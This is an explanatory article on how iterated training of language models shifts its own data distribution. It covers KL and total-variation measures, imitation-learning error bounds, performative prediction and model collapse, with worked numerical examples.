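# Distribution shift in iterated training: how a model's updates change its next training data, and what bounds the drift

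## How training in rounds works, and how drift is measured

In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. The cause is usually outside the model, such as when a hospital buys a different scanner or shoppers change their habits. In much of current language model training, the training itself causes the shift, because the model generates the examples it learns from and each update changes what it generates next.

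For each prompt, a language model gives every possible output some probability. Seen this way the model is a policy (the word comes from reinforcement learning), written π, and π_k is the policy after k rounds of training. One round has three steps:

1. Sample a dataset D_k of outputs from π_k.
2. Grade the outputs, or filter them.
3. Update the policy on the result, which gives π_(k+1).

The next dataset then comes from π_(k+1), and the cycle repeats.

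Four familiar procedures have this shape. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank outputs, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings, and the policy learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made OpenAI's InstructGPT models this way in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. In reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, a program replaces the reward model and compares a final answer with the known solution or runs code against tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used this method. In filtering and fine-tuning, the model generates candidate solutions, a check discards the wrong ones, and supervised training on the rest produces the next model. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) applied this over several iterations to maths and programming problems.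 In plain retraining on generated text, the new model learns from whatever the old one produced, without any grading.

The length of a round varies a lot. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek-AI generated 8,192 outputs at a time, 16 for each question, split them into 16 batches, and made one update on each batch before sampling again. The run lasted 10,400 updates, or 650 rounds. RLHF can also have a second, slower loop. After many updates against one reward model, people rank outputs from the improved policy, and a new reward model learns from those rankings. Ouyang and colleagues note that this outer loop can run continuously, although most of their comparisons came from policies that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Developers also chain the procedures. DeepSeek-R1 went through reinforcement learning, then a filtering stage,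 then reinforcement learning again. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the data for the filtering stage, with other material mixed in, came to about 800,000 samples.

In supervised training on a fixed dataset, the model's updates don't change its training data. Every pass uses the same examples, however much the model has changed, so a bad update makes the model worse without making the data worse. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training (the stages that follow a language model's initial training on a large body of text), Lambert traces this difference to the source of the samples, which is a dataset in supervised training and the model itself in reinforcement learning.

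### What can shift

The data of a round consist of prompts x, outputs y and grades r. Their joint distribution is a product of three factors:

P_k(x, y, r) = ρ_k(x) × π_k(y | x) × g_k(r | x, y)

Here ρ_k is the distribution of prompts and g_k describes the grading. A policy update directly changes only the middle factor, but the other two can change as well.

When prompts come from users, their distribution shifts as the model changes. Most of the prompts used to train InstructGPT came from people trying out earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. For the very first models, Ouyang and colleagues asked their hired labellers to write prompts, because users of the original GPT-3 did not often submit instructions. People ask a model for what they expect it to do, so a model that follows instructions attracts more instructions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's maths and coding problems did not come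 from users, so they could not shift in this way.

Within a single output there is a further kind of shift. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it chooses the next token given the prompt and everything it has generated so far. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, treat that partial output as the state s_t in which the policy acts. The probability of a finished output is then a product over its tokens:

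π(y | x) = π(y_1 | s_1) × π(y_2 | s_2) × … × π(y_T | s_T)

When a policy changes how it chooses an early token, it reaches different partial outputs later, even if it would continue each of them as before. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning. After each "wait", the policy had to continue from a partial output that earlier versions seldom reached.

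Finished outputs shift as a result, and it is their distribution that "drift" refers to here, always measured from some stated starting point.

Grades are the least obvious case. A program that checks maths answers gives the same answer the same verdict in every round. But GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm that DeepSeek-AI used, turns each verdict into a relative score before the update by subtracting the average reward of all the outputs sampled for that question and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose there are 16 outputs, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If only one is correct, its score is about 3.9. If 15 are correct, each of them scores about 0.26. The same correct answer can therefore carry a fifteenth of the weight it had earlier, because more of the other outputs are now correct. In RLHF the grader can change too, whenever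 developers train a new reward model.

### Measuring the difference between two policies

Most of the theory can be explained with a small example that has one prompt and three possible answers, A, B and C. The starting policy π_0 gives these answers probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the policy almost never gives the best answer. The table compares π_0 with π′, an altered policy chosen by hand.

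| Answer | Reward | π_0 | π′ | ln(π′/π_0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.336 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.322 |
| C | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 2.303 |

Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same event. Here that event is "the answer is not A", which goes from 0.30 to 0.50, so the TV is 0.20. TV also equals half the sum of the absolute differences in the answers' probabilities, here (0.20 + 0.11 + 0.09) / 2, so it can be calculated without checking every event. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists another equivalent form, in which draws from the two policies are paired so that they agree as often as possible, and TV is the share of pairs that still disagree. At a TV of 0.20, four pairs in five can agree.

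Total variation (TV) measures how much probability moves, regardless of how large the change is relative to a token's original probability. Qi and colleagues compare a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 with one whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The first becomes a hundred times more likely, but its probability rises by less than 0.01. The second loses 0.19, even though its ratio of new to old probability, about 0.81, suggests a small change.

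Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence works with the ratios. It is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, taken over samples from the first distribution:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. KL is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It becomes infinite if P gives some probability to an output that Q rules out. Since the average runs over P's samples, the order matters, and the two orders have names. Reverse KL averages over samples from the policy in training; forward KL averages over samples from the reference or target. For the example:

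- reverse: KL(π′ ‖ π_0) = 0.50 × (−0.336) + 0.40 × 0.322 + 0.10 × 2.303 ≈ 0.191 nats
- forward: KL(π_0 ‖ π′) = 0.70 × 0.336 + 0.29 × (−0.322) + 0.01 × (−2.303) ≈ 0.119 nats

C contributes the most to the reverse figure because π′ produces it ten times as often as π_0 did. It contributes little to the forward figure because π_0 produces it only once in a hundred samples.

The two directions can differ far more than this. Suppose an update removes C entirely and divides its 0.01 between A and B in proportion to their probabilities. The TV is 0.01 and the reverse KL is about 0.010 nats, so both are small, but the forward KL is infinite. A low KL is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its direction, especially when the concern is rare outputs.

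Lambert notes in *Regularization*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that practitioners say "KL distance" although KL is not a true distance. A true distance is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. KL has neither property, and the second failure is more serious for training in rounds. If a second update moves the policy from π′ to (0.30, 0.40, 0.30), the reverse KL of that step is 0.176 nats. The KLs of the two steps sum to 0.367 nats, but the reverse KL from π_0 to the final policy is 0.895 nats, more than twice as much. So even when the KL of each round is small, their sum does not bound the total KL. TV is a true distance, so the sum of its per-round values does bound the total. Here TV is 0.20 for each step and 0.40 overall.

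Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P ‖ Q) / 2)

The proof of Pinsker's inequality sorts the outputs into two groups, those to which P gives more probability than Q does, and the rest. Treating each group as a single outcome leaves the TV unchanged and can only lower the KL, so it is enough to prove the inequality for two outcomes. If P gives the first outcome probability p and Q gives it q, the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) states the bound as KL ≥ 2(p − q)². Both sides have zero value and zero slope at p = q. With q fixed, the second derivative in p is 1/(p(1 − p)) on the left, which is at least 4, and exactly 4 on the right, so the left side is never smaller. In the example, the inequality gives an upper bound on the TV of 0.309 from the reverse KL and 0.244 from the forward KL, while the true value is 0.20.

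Entropy describes a single distribution and measures how spread out it is:

H(P) = −Σ P(y) ln P(y)

Entropy is zero when one output has all the probability. For three answers, it has a maximum of ln 3, about 1.10 nats, when all three are equally likely. The entropy of π_0 is 0.655 nats and that of π′ is 0.943, so π′ is more varied. Entropy does not depend on which outputs hold the probability. If A and C swap probabilities in π_0, the entropy stays at 0.655, but the TV between the old policy and the new one is 0.69.

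Entropy also helps to place supervised training among these measures. Write π_D for the distribution behind a fixed dataset. As Lambert shows, splitting the logarithm in the forward KL gives

KL(π_D ‖ π) = −H(π_D) + (average of −ln π(y) over the data)

The first term does not depend on the model, and the second is the standard supervised loss, so minimising that loss is the same as minimising the forward KL to the data.

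### From single answers to long outputs

Real outputs have hundreds or thousands of tokens. Because the probability of an output is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum, and so the KL of a whole output is a sum of expected per-token terms:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_t E[ KL( π(· | s_t) ‖ π_ref(· | s_t) ) ]

Here π_ref is the reference policy, and the expectation E is over partial outputs s_t sampled from π, the first of the two policies. Partial outputs that π never produces therefore add nothing to the sum, however much the two policies would differ on them.

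The sum also means that small differences add up. At an average of 0.001 nats per token, an output of 2,000 tokens has a KL of 2 nats. Pinsker's inequality then bounds TV by 1, which is no constraint because TV can never exceed 1. For this range, *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), which at 2 nats gives 0.93, still a weak guarantee. The KLs reported for two training runs can differ by a factor of a thousand just because one is averaged over tokens and the other is summed.

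Nobody can compute the KL of whole outputs exactly, because the sum runs over every possible string. The usual estimate samples outputs from the first policy and averages their log-ratios. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that this estimate is right on average but noisy, and that it can be negative although the true KL cannot. In the three-answer example, a single sample from π′ is A half the time, which gives an estimate of −0.336. They still sample outputs, but at each partial output they compute the exact KL over all possible next tokens instead of using only the sampled token. This keeps the average the same and never increases the variance. In tests on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, the variance fell substantially.

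Researchers also usually average the KL over a set of prompts, which can hide a large change on a few of them. The average is still useful. Lambert reports that practitioners watch the KL curve during a run, and that a very large value usually points to a bug or a broken model. He also reports that they used to be concerned with distance from the model at the start of reinforcement learning. Recently, in training for long tasks with tools, they have focused increasingly on distance from the sampling policy, which is the version of the model that generated the current data.

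All these measures give the size of a change, for an arbitrarily chosen π′. In a real run, the updates determine the next policy, which generates the data for the following update. The remaining questions are which way the distribution moves over many rounds and what stops it.

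## Why a changed policy changes its own training data

A policy affects its own data both within a single output and across training rounds. The theory for single outputs comes from work on robots and game players that copy an expert, and the theory for rounds comes from work on predictions that change what people do.

### Within one output

In supervised training on human-written text, a language model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it. When it generates text, the earlier tokens are its own. Suppose it chooses a wrong token 0.1% of the time when all the earlier tokens are correct. The probability that a 1,000-token output has no errors is then 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, so about 63% of such outputs contain at least one error. The share is just under 10% at 100 tokens and over 99% at 5,000.

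The number of wrong tokens that follow an error depends on whether the model recovers. An output of 1,000 tokens contains one wrong token on average if the model always recovers at once, but 368 if the first error makes every later token wrong. Without recovery, the number of wrong tokens also rises much faster with length. Going from 10 tokens to 100 raises the average from 0.055 to 4.9, roughly ninetyfold.

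In imitation learning, a learner copies an expert's decisions from recorded demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general bound on how much worse than the expert the learner can do. Let e be the learner's error rate in the situations that the expert meets, let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The learner's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most T²e. This is because the chance of leaving the expert's path over T steps is at most Te. The training error doesn't measure what the learner does after that, so the bound has to allow for the maximum cost at every remaining step, which adds up to at most T.

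Some problems do produce this much error, up to a constant factor. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen whose formula fits a learner that must copy a 0 or a 1 from the previous step at each step. After one slip, it copies the wrong value until it slips again. With a slip rate of 0.1%, an average of 284 values in 1,000 are wrong.

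Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts from a learner trained on expert demonstrations and then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current learner and record the situations it reaches.
2. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of them.
3. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new learner on the whole set.

DAgger's guarantee depends on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. After enough iterations, at least one of the learners has a total cost at most uTe above the expert's, plus a constant, where e is now the error rate that the best policy in the class could reach on the collected situations. We can prove the uTe term by starting with a run that the learner controls throughout and handing control to the expert one step earlier each time. Each change affects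 the cost by at most u times the chance that the two disagree at that step, and these chances sum to Te. The performance difference identity, which comes up later with limits on policy updates, splits a difference in the same way. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost is of order Te. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain copying.

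The experiments show why more demonstrations alone may not help. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human steered along a track the kart could fall off. A controller trained only on the human's laps didn't improve with more data, because the laps were similar and seldom included a recovery. After 15 iterations with one lap of data each, DAgger's controller never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The controller trained to copy it often got stuck right up against obstacles, a position missing from its training data.

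*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) weakens the claim that plain copying scales quadratically with T. It analyses whole runs, rather than single steps, for learners trained with logarithmic loss, the standard loss for language models. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner uses one policy for all steps, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows only linearly with T. If the total reward also has a fixed range, that number does not grow with T. Asking the expert for corrections, as DAgger does, can't improve on this without further assumptions. For experts that act partly at random, which are a closer analogy to human writers, quadratic growth can still occur in the worst case.

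These results are compatible with the T²e bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. Longer demonstrations contain more information, so that rate can fall as T grows. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks did not make the copy worse. Their small language generation experiments mostly showed the same, though less clearly.

The 63% figure also applies to a policy before and after an update. If the update changes the next-token probabilities by a TV of at most 0.001 at every partial output, the old and new versions can be paired so that they agree on each next token at least 99.9% of the time. Over 1,000 tokens, though, up to 63% of their outputs can differ somewhere. In general, the TV between whole outputs is at most 1 − (1 − δ)^T, where δ is the largest TV at any one token and T is the number of tokens. On-policy training,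 like DAgger, collects the partial outputs that the new version reaches. But it usually gets only a grade for the whole output, while DAgger gets an expert's correction at every step.

### Across rounds

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models that change the data on which they will later be retrained. One of their examples is a bank that predicts a high risk of default for a customer and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. Repeated retraining is then

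θ_(k+1) = the θ that minimises the average loss over data from D(θ_k)

For a language model that trains on its own filtered outputs, D(θ_k) is the distribution of outputs that pass the filter. The model generates its data directly, whereas the bank influences its data through its customers' behaviour.

The basic theory assumes that D has no memory. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the environment reacting to each model as if it were the first. A fixed prompt set and a fixed grader satisfy this assumption, but users who have formed habits with earlier models may not.

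The sensitivity s limits how far the data can move when the parameters move:

W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ s × ‖θ − φ‖

Here W is the Wasserstein-1 (earth mover's) distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike TV, it depends on how far apart the data points are.

The convergence theorem needs two more quantities. A loss is strongly convex with constant γ if it curves upwards in the parameters at least as much as a parabola whose second derivative is γ. The smoothness constant L is the most that the gradient of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. If s < γ/L, repeated retraining converges to a single point θ*, and the distance to it shrinks geometrically:

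‖θ_k − θ*‖ ≤ (sL/γ)^k × ‖θ_0 − θ*‖

Mathematicians call this a linear rate. Ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of about 1,000 when sL/γ = 0.5, but the same reduction takes 66 rounds when sL/γ = 0.9.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title, give a short proof. Take two models θ and φ, and write G(θ) and G(φ) for the models that retraining produces from them. At G(φ), the average gradient on data from D(φ) is zero, because G(φ) minimises the loss there. Now switch to data from D(θ). The data have moved by at most s‖θ − φ‖, so the gradient at G(φ) is now at most Ls‖θ − φ‖. But G(θ) is the minimum for these data, and strong convexity makes the gradient at any other point at least γ times the distance to the minimum. Therefore

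γ × ‖G(φ) − G(θ)‖ ≤ Ls × ‖θ − φ‖

Dividing by γ shows that retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most sL/γ. When that factor is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that retraining leaves exactly one model unchanged, and that repeated retraining converges to it from any starting model.

Without the assumptions, retraining can fail to converge even in very simple problems. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the model is a number between 0 and 1 that predicts an outcome. The outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. In another, the loss is linear in θ, so it has no curvature, and retraining jumps between the two ends of the allowed range however small s is. The theorem's rate also cannot be improved. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*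 (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) constructs a problem in which the distance shrinks no faster than the theorem guarantees.

### A one-dimensional example

Let the data be numbers with mean m + sθ, and let the model be a single number θ that estimates this mean by minimising half the squared error. The best estimate is the mean itself, so

θ_(k+1) = m + sθ_k

Here γ and L both equal 1, so the threshold is s = 1. The table uses θ_0 = 0 as the starting point and m = 1 throughout.

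| s | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Round 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.998 | 2.000 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 6.51 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 50 | none |
| 1.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 3.31 | 15.9 | 1,164 | none |

Below the threshold, the model settles at m/(1 − s). The outside influence m is the same in every row, but the feedback multiplies it by 2 when s is 0.5 and by 10 when s is 0.9. At s = 1.1 there is still a fixed point at −10, but if the model starts anywhere else, its distance from −10 grows by 10% each round.

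A fixed point can therefore exist even if retraining never reaches it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the question of whether one exists to economists of the 1950s, who asked whether a published forecast could still come true after people had reacted to it. It can if the outcome is bounded and depends continuously on the forecast.

Now suppose the model trains only on its own outputs. A model with estimate θ generates numbers with mean θ, so m = 0 and s = 1, and the map becomes θ_(k+1) = θ_k. This case is exactly at the threshold, where the theorem guarantees nothing. Every value of θ is a fixed point. If the estimate moves from 3 to 3.1, it stays at 3.1 because the new data also have mean 3.1. Real rounds use finite samples, which add a random error to every update. The next section covers how those errors accumulate.

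The three-answer policy behaves the same way. Supervised training minimises the forward KL to the data, and if the data are unlimited samples from π_0, the minimum is π_0. Training on unlimited samples from π′ would likewise reproduce π′ exactly.

A fixed share of outside data changes this. If 10% of each round's data come from a source with mean 5, then m = 0.5 and s = 0.9, and the model settles at 5 from any starting point. With a smaller share, the model still settles at 5 but takes longer.

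### Stable and optimal points

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it minimises the loss on the data it produces. Such models are the fixed points of retraining. A model is performatively optimal if its loss on its own data is lower than any other model's loss on that other model's data.

They illustrate the difference between the stable and optimal points with a biased coin. A feature x is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + μx + sθx. Retraining gives θ_(k+1) = μ + sθ_k, the map from the one-dimensional example, so the stable point is μ/(1 − s). The optimal point is μ/(1 − 2s). With μ = 0.2 and s = 0.2, the stable point is 0.25 and the optimal point is 0.333. When x is +1, the stable model correctly predicts 0.75, and its average squared error is 0.1875. The optimal model predicts 0.833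 when the true probability is only 0.767, but its error is lower, at 0.1833, because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. Retraining from the optimal point would move the model back towards 0.25.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of reducing the loss learning and steering. Learning fits the current data better, while steering changes the data so that a lower loss is possible. When a model trains on its own outputs with the standard supervised loss, its expected loss is the average of −ln π(y) over those outputs. This is the policy's entropy, which is lowest when the policy always gives the same answer. Any such policy is therefore performatively optimal, including one that always answers A, the answer with reward 0. Plain retraining doesn't steer toward these policies, because it treats each round's data as fixed. Reinforcement learning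 does steer, because it maximises expected reward over the policy's own outputs and accounts for how an update changes them.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that stability can be checked by collecting data from the current model, retraining, and seeing whether the model stays the same. Checking optimality requires knowing what data every other model would produce. In pure self-training, though, every policy passes the stability check, so the check is useless. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges what they already believe.

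When s is small, the choice between a stable point and an optimal point matters less. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two are at most 2Ks/γ apart, where K is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.

### What carries over to neural networks

Strong convexity in the parameters is the first assumption to fail. A strongly convex loss has only one minimum, but swapping two hidden units in a neural network gives different parameters that compute the same function. The theorem also assumes that every round finds the exact minimum on unlimited data. Perdomo and colleagues relax both requirements. One gradient step per round is enough if s stays below a stricter limit. With finite data, retraining ends up close to the stable point, but their guarantee requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, so it is of little practical use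 for text.

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid the first problem by measuring distances between models' predictions instead of their parameters. Squared error is strongly convex in the predictions, whatever the network's architecture. But they need a stronger condition on the data: when the predictions change a little, the χ² divergence between the old and new data distributions must stay small. This divergence is the sum, over all outcomes, of the squared change in probability divided by the original probability. In the three-answer example, the change from π_0 to π′ has a χ² divergence of 0.91, and answer C contributes 0.81 of that total because its original probability was only 0.01. The condition is therefore hardest to meet when rare outputs become common, which is often the goal of training with a reward.

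Under these assumptions the predictions converge geometrically if the constant √(C × s_χ) × M/γ is below 1. Here s_χ is the sensitivity in χ² terms, M is the largest gradient of the loss with respect to a prediction, and C limits how much the shift in the data can distort distances between models. But the theorem also requires that the average of any two models' predictions is the prediction of some model in the class, and a network of fixed size does not generally satisfy this. For such networks Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result for squared error. The constant has to be below one half, and the predictions only get close to the stable ones. How close they get depends on how well the network can approximate the best possible predictor.

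One test of this result used real credit data and a two-layer network with six hidden units. In the simulated reaction, rejected applicants redrew some of their features at random. Retraining converged in the settings where the theory guaranteed it would. This is evidence that the result can hold without convexity in the parameters, but the test setup is very different from a language model that generates its own training text.

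Khorsandi and colleagues removed C from the constant by changing the condition on the data, and then asked whether older datasets could help. They prove that training on an equal mix of the last two rounds' data converges for values of the constant up to about 1.155 when C is close to 1. In a credit simulation like Mofakhami and colleagues', the mix nearly halved the change in loss that each new model caused, especially in early rounds. Including more past rounds helped further, but each addition helped less. Under Perdomo and colleagues' original assumptions, there are problems where no weighting of past datasets can shrink the distance by more than a factor of sL/(2γ) per round.

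The one-dimensional map falls outside their theorem because its gradients are unbounded, but it shows when averaging helps. If the data move in the opposite direction to the model, so that θ_(k+1) = 1 − 1.1θ_k, retraining on only the latest dataset overshoots by more each round, while retraining on the average of the last two datasets converges to 0.476. If the data move with the model and the coefficient is +1.1, averaging only slows the growth, from 10% a round to about 7%. If a model trains only on its own outputs, old and new, with m = 0 and s = 1, it settles at a weighted average of its first two positions, whatever those were.

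## How rare outputs disappear when a model retrains on its own samples

A model that retrains on its own output would reproduce itself exactly if the sample were unlimited, but a finite sample can leave out rare answers. Suppose the three-answer policy π_0 generates 100 answers, and the next policy gives each answer a probability equal to its share of those 100. C has a probability of 0.01, so it appears once on average, but the chance that it doesn't appear is 0.99^100 ≈ 37%. If C is missing, the next policy gives it a probability of zero, so no later dataset can contain it.

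This loss of rare outputs and variety is usually called model collapse, and a loop in which a model trains on its own output is called self-consuming. Researchers define collapse in different ways, which partly explains why they disagree about how serious it is. In the loops discussed here, nothing grades or filters the outputs.

### A random walk with dead ends

Each answer's expected probability stays the same from one round to the next. If C has probability 0.01 now, its expected probability in the next round is also 0.01, because the datasets with no C are balanced by others with two or three. But an answer whose probability reaches zero stays at zero, so eventually one answer has all the probability. C's final probability is therefore either 0 or 1, and since its average stays at 0.01, it must end at 1 in 1% of runs. A ends with all the probability in 70% of runs and B in 29%. *A theoretical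 basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) proves more generally that, without outside data, the distribution converges to a single randomly determined outcome.

One measure of variety is the chance that two samples from the policy differ, which is 0.426 for π_0. Two samples from the next policy amount to two draws from the dataset of N answers. With probability 1/N, both draws pick the same item and so cannot differ. Otherwise they are independent samples from the old policy and differ with the same probability as before. The expected chance of a difference is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/N each round. With 100 samples per round, it halves in about 69 rounds, and with a million it takes about 690,000.

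Rare outputs can disappear long before that. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, bound how long an output survives by the number of copies it starts with. Each copy in one dataset leaves about one copy in the next, on average, though it may leave none or several. Let g_k be the chance that a copy in the first round's data still has descendants in round k's data. Then g_1 = 1, and since the number of copies a single copy leaves is close to a Poisson distribution with mean 1,

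g_k = 1 − exp(−g_(k−1))

If an output has c expected copies in the first round's data, the probability that it is still present in round k is at least 1 − exp(−c × g_k), where g_k lies between 1/k and 3/k. Output C has one expected copy (c = 1), and the chance that it has disappeared is 37% after one round, 53% after two and about 84% after ten.

Dataset size matters here only through its effect on c. A phrase expected to appear once in a million-token dataset is as likely to vanish in the first round as C is, while a word expected to appear 1,000 times will almost certainly survive 100 rounds. Suresh and colleagues checked their bounds on n-gram models, which predict the next word by counting short word sequences. They trained these models recursively on Wikipedia text, with a million tokens per generation. The number of surviving items stayed close to the bounds, even for longer sequences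 that the theory does not cover.

For continuous data, the same walk narrows the distribution. Suresh and colleagues fit a normal distribution to n samples, draw n new samples from the fit, and repeat. With the unbiased variance estimate, the average variance over many runs stays constant, yet the variance goes to zero in almost every run because the errors multiply. A quantity that is equally likely to grow or shrink by half each round has a constant average, but one rise and one fall leave it at 0.75 of its starting value. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up while the rest collapse. Their bound implies that with 100 samples a round, there is at least a 95% chance that the standard deviation has fallen below a tenth of its starting value after about 2,100 rounds. The required number of rounds grows in proportion to n.

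A learner that copies frequencies is a simplification. A neural network can give some probability to an answer that is missing from its data, so C might return. How much probability C gets depends on the network's biases, which are discussed under iterated learning.

### Replacing, mixing and accumulating data

Outside data can pull the policy back to where it started, but nothing in this walk does. How well this works depends on what happens to the old data, as the one-number model shows most clearly. Each round, the model estimates a mean from N samples with variance v around the current mean. The first round uses N real samples, so the error of the first estimate has variance v/N. The new sampling error in round k, e_k, also has variance v/N and is independent of the earlier errors.

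**Replacing.** Each round keeps only samples from the latest model. Their average is the model's estimate plus a new error:

θ_k = θ_(k−1) + e_k

The variances of independent errors add, so after k rounds the error variance is kv/N. It grows without limit.

**Mixing.** A fraction f of each round's samples are new real ones, and the rest come from the latest model. Only the model's samples carry over the old error. If d_k is the distance of the estimate from the true mean, then

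d_k = (1 − f) × d_(k−1) + e_k

and the variance V_k of this distance follows

V_k = (1 − f)² × V_(k−1) + v/N

Setting V_k equal to V_(k−1) gives the ceiling, (v/N) / (1 − (1 − f)²). At f = 0.1, the ceiling is 5.3 v/N. For small f, it is close to v/(2fN), so halving the share of real data roughly doubles the ceiling.

**Accumulating.** Each round adds N samples from the latest model to everything collected so far, including the original real data. In round k there are k batches. The first k − 1 have an average of θ_(k−1), because that is how the last model got its estimate, and the new batch has an average of θ_(k−1) + e_k. Therefore

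θ_k = [(k − 1) × θ_(k−1) + θ_(k−1) + e_k] / k = θ_(k−1) + e_k/k

The error variance is (v/N) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²). This sum never exceeds π²/6, so the error variance stays below 1.645 v/N.

A growing dataset isn't enough to produce this ceiling. If round k instead draws kN new samples from the latest model and discards all earlier data, the error variance is (v/N) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k), which grows slowly but without limit. The table gives the error variances in units of v/N.

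| Data rule | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| Replace with a growing dataset | 1 | 2.93 | 5.19 | none |
| Mix, 1% real | 1 | 9.15 | 43.5 | 50.3 |
| Mix, 10% real | 1 | 4.62 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| Accumulate | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.645 |

The ceiling for mixing assumes new real samples every round. If each round reuses the same 0.1N real samples, their sampling error never averages out, and the ceiling rises to 14.7 v/N. Either way, the generated samples add no information about the true mean. With 10% new real data each round, a developer who could identify the real samples from the first ten rounds and train only on those would have an error variance of 0.53 v/N instead of 4.62 v/N. This is hard to do with data from the open web because generated text is difficult to detect reliably.

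In the three-answer example, accumulating also preserves nearly all the variety. With batches of 100, the expected chance that two samples differ falls by 1.6% in total, however many rounds follow, compared with 1% in every round under replacement. But if the original 100 real samples contain no C, accumulation can't bring it back. Mixing can, because if each of the 100 samples has a 10% chance of being real, a real C turns up about once in ten rounds. With this mix, the expected chance that two samples differ settles about 5% below its starting value.

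Borkar proves separately that with any positive share of outside data, the long-run average of the distributions is the true distribution, but the distributions from individual rounds scatter around it. He calls this "degeneration" to distinguish it from collapse. The theorem does not limit the scatter, and in the table a 1% share of real data barely slows the growth over the first ten rounds.

### Conditions for stability

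Neural networks also make errors that don't come from sampling. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list two sources of these errors: the model class may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best model in the class. These errors can push the model in the same direction every round, so they may not cancel out.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, prove a bound that allows for this. They consider a learner trained on the mixed data of round k and ask how far its loss on real data can exceed its training loss. Part of the gap comes from learning on a finite dataset. The rest comes from drift, and in the notation used here it is proportional to

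M × d × [1 − (1 − f)^k] / f

Here M is the maximum loss, f is the share of real data, and d is the total variation distance between the mixed data a generation learns from and the data it then produces. Each generation adds at most d to the distance from the real distribution, and mixing passes on only a fraction 1 − f of the distance so far. At f = 0.1, the multiplier of M × d is 6.5 after ten generations and never exceeds 10. As f approaches zero, the multiplier approaches the number of generations, so drift can grow in proportion to that number. This is a worst case in which all errors point the same way. Independent sampling errors partly cancel, and at f = 0.1 they raise the standard error by a factor of only 2.3.

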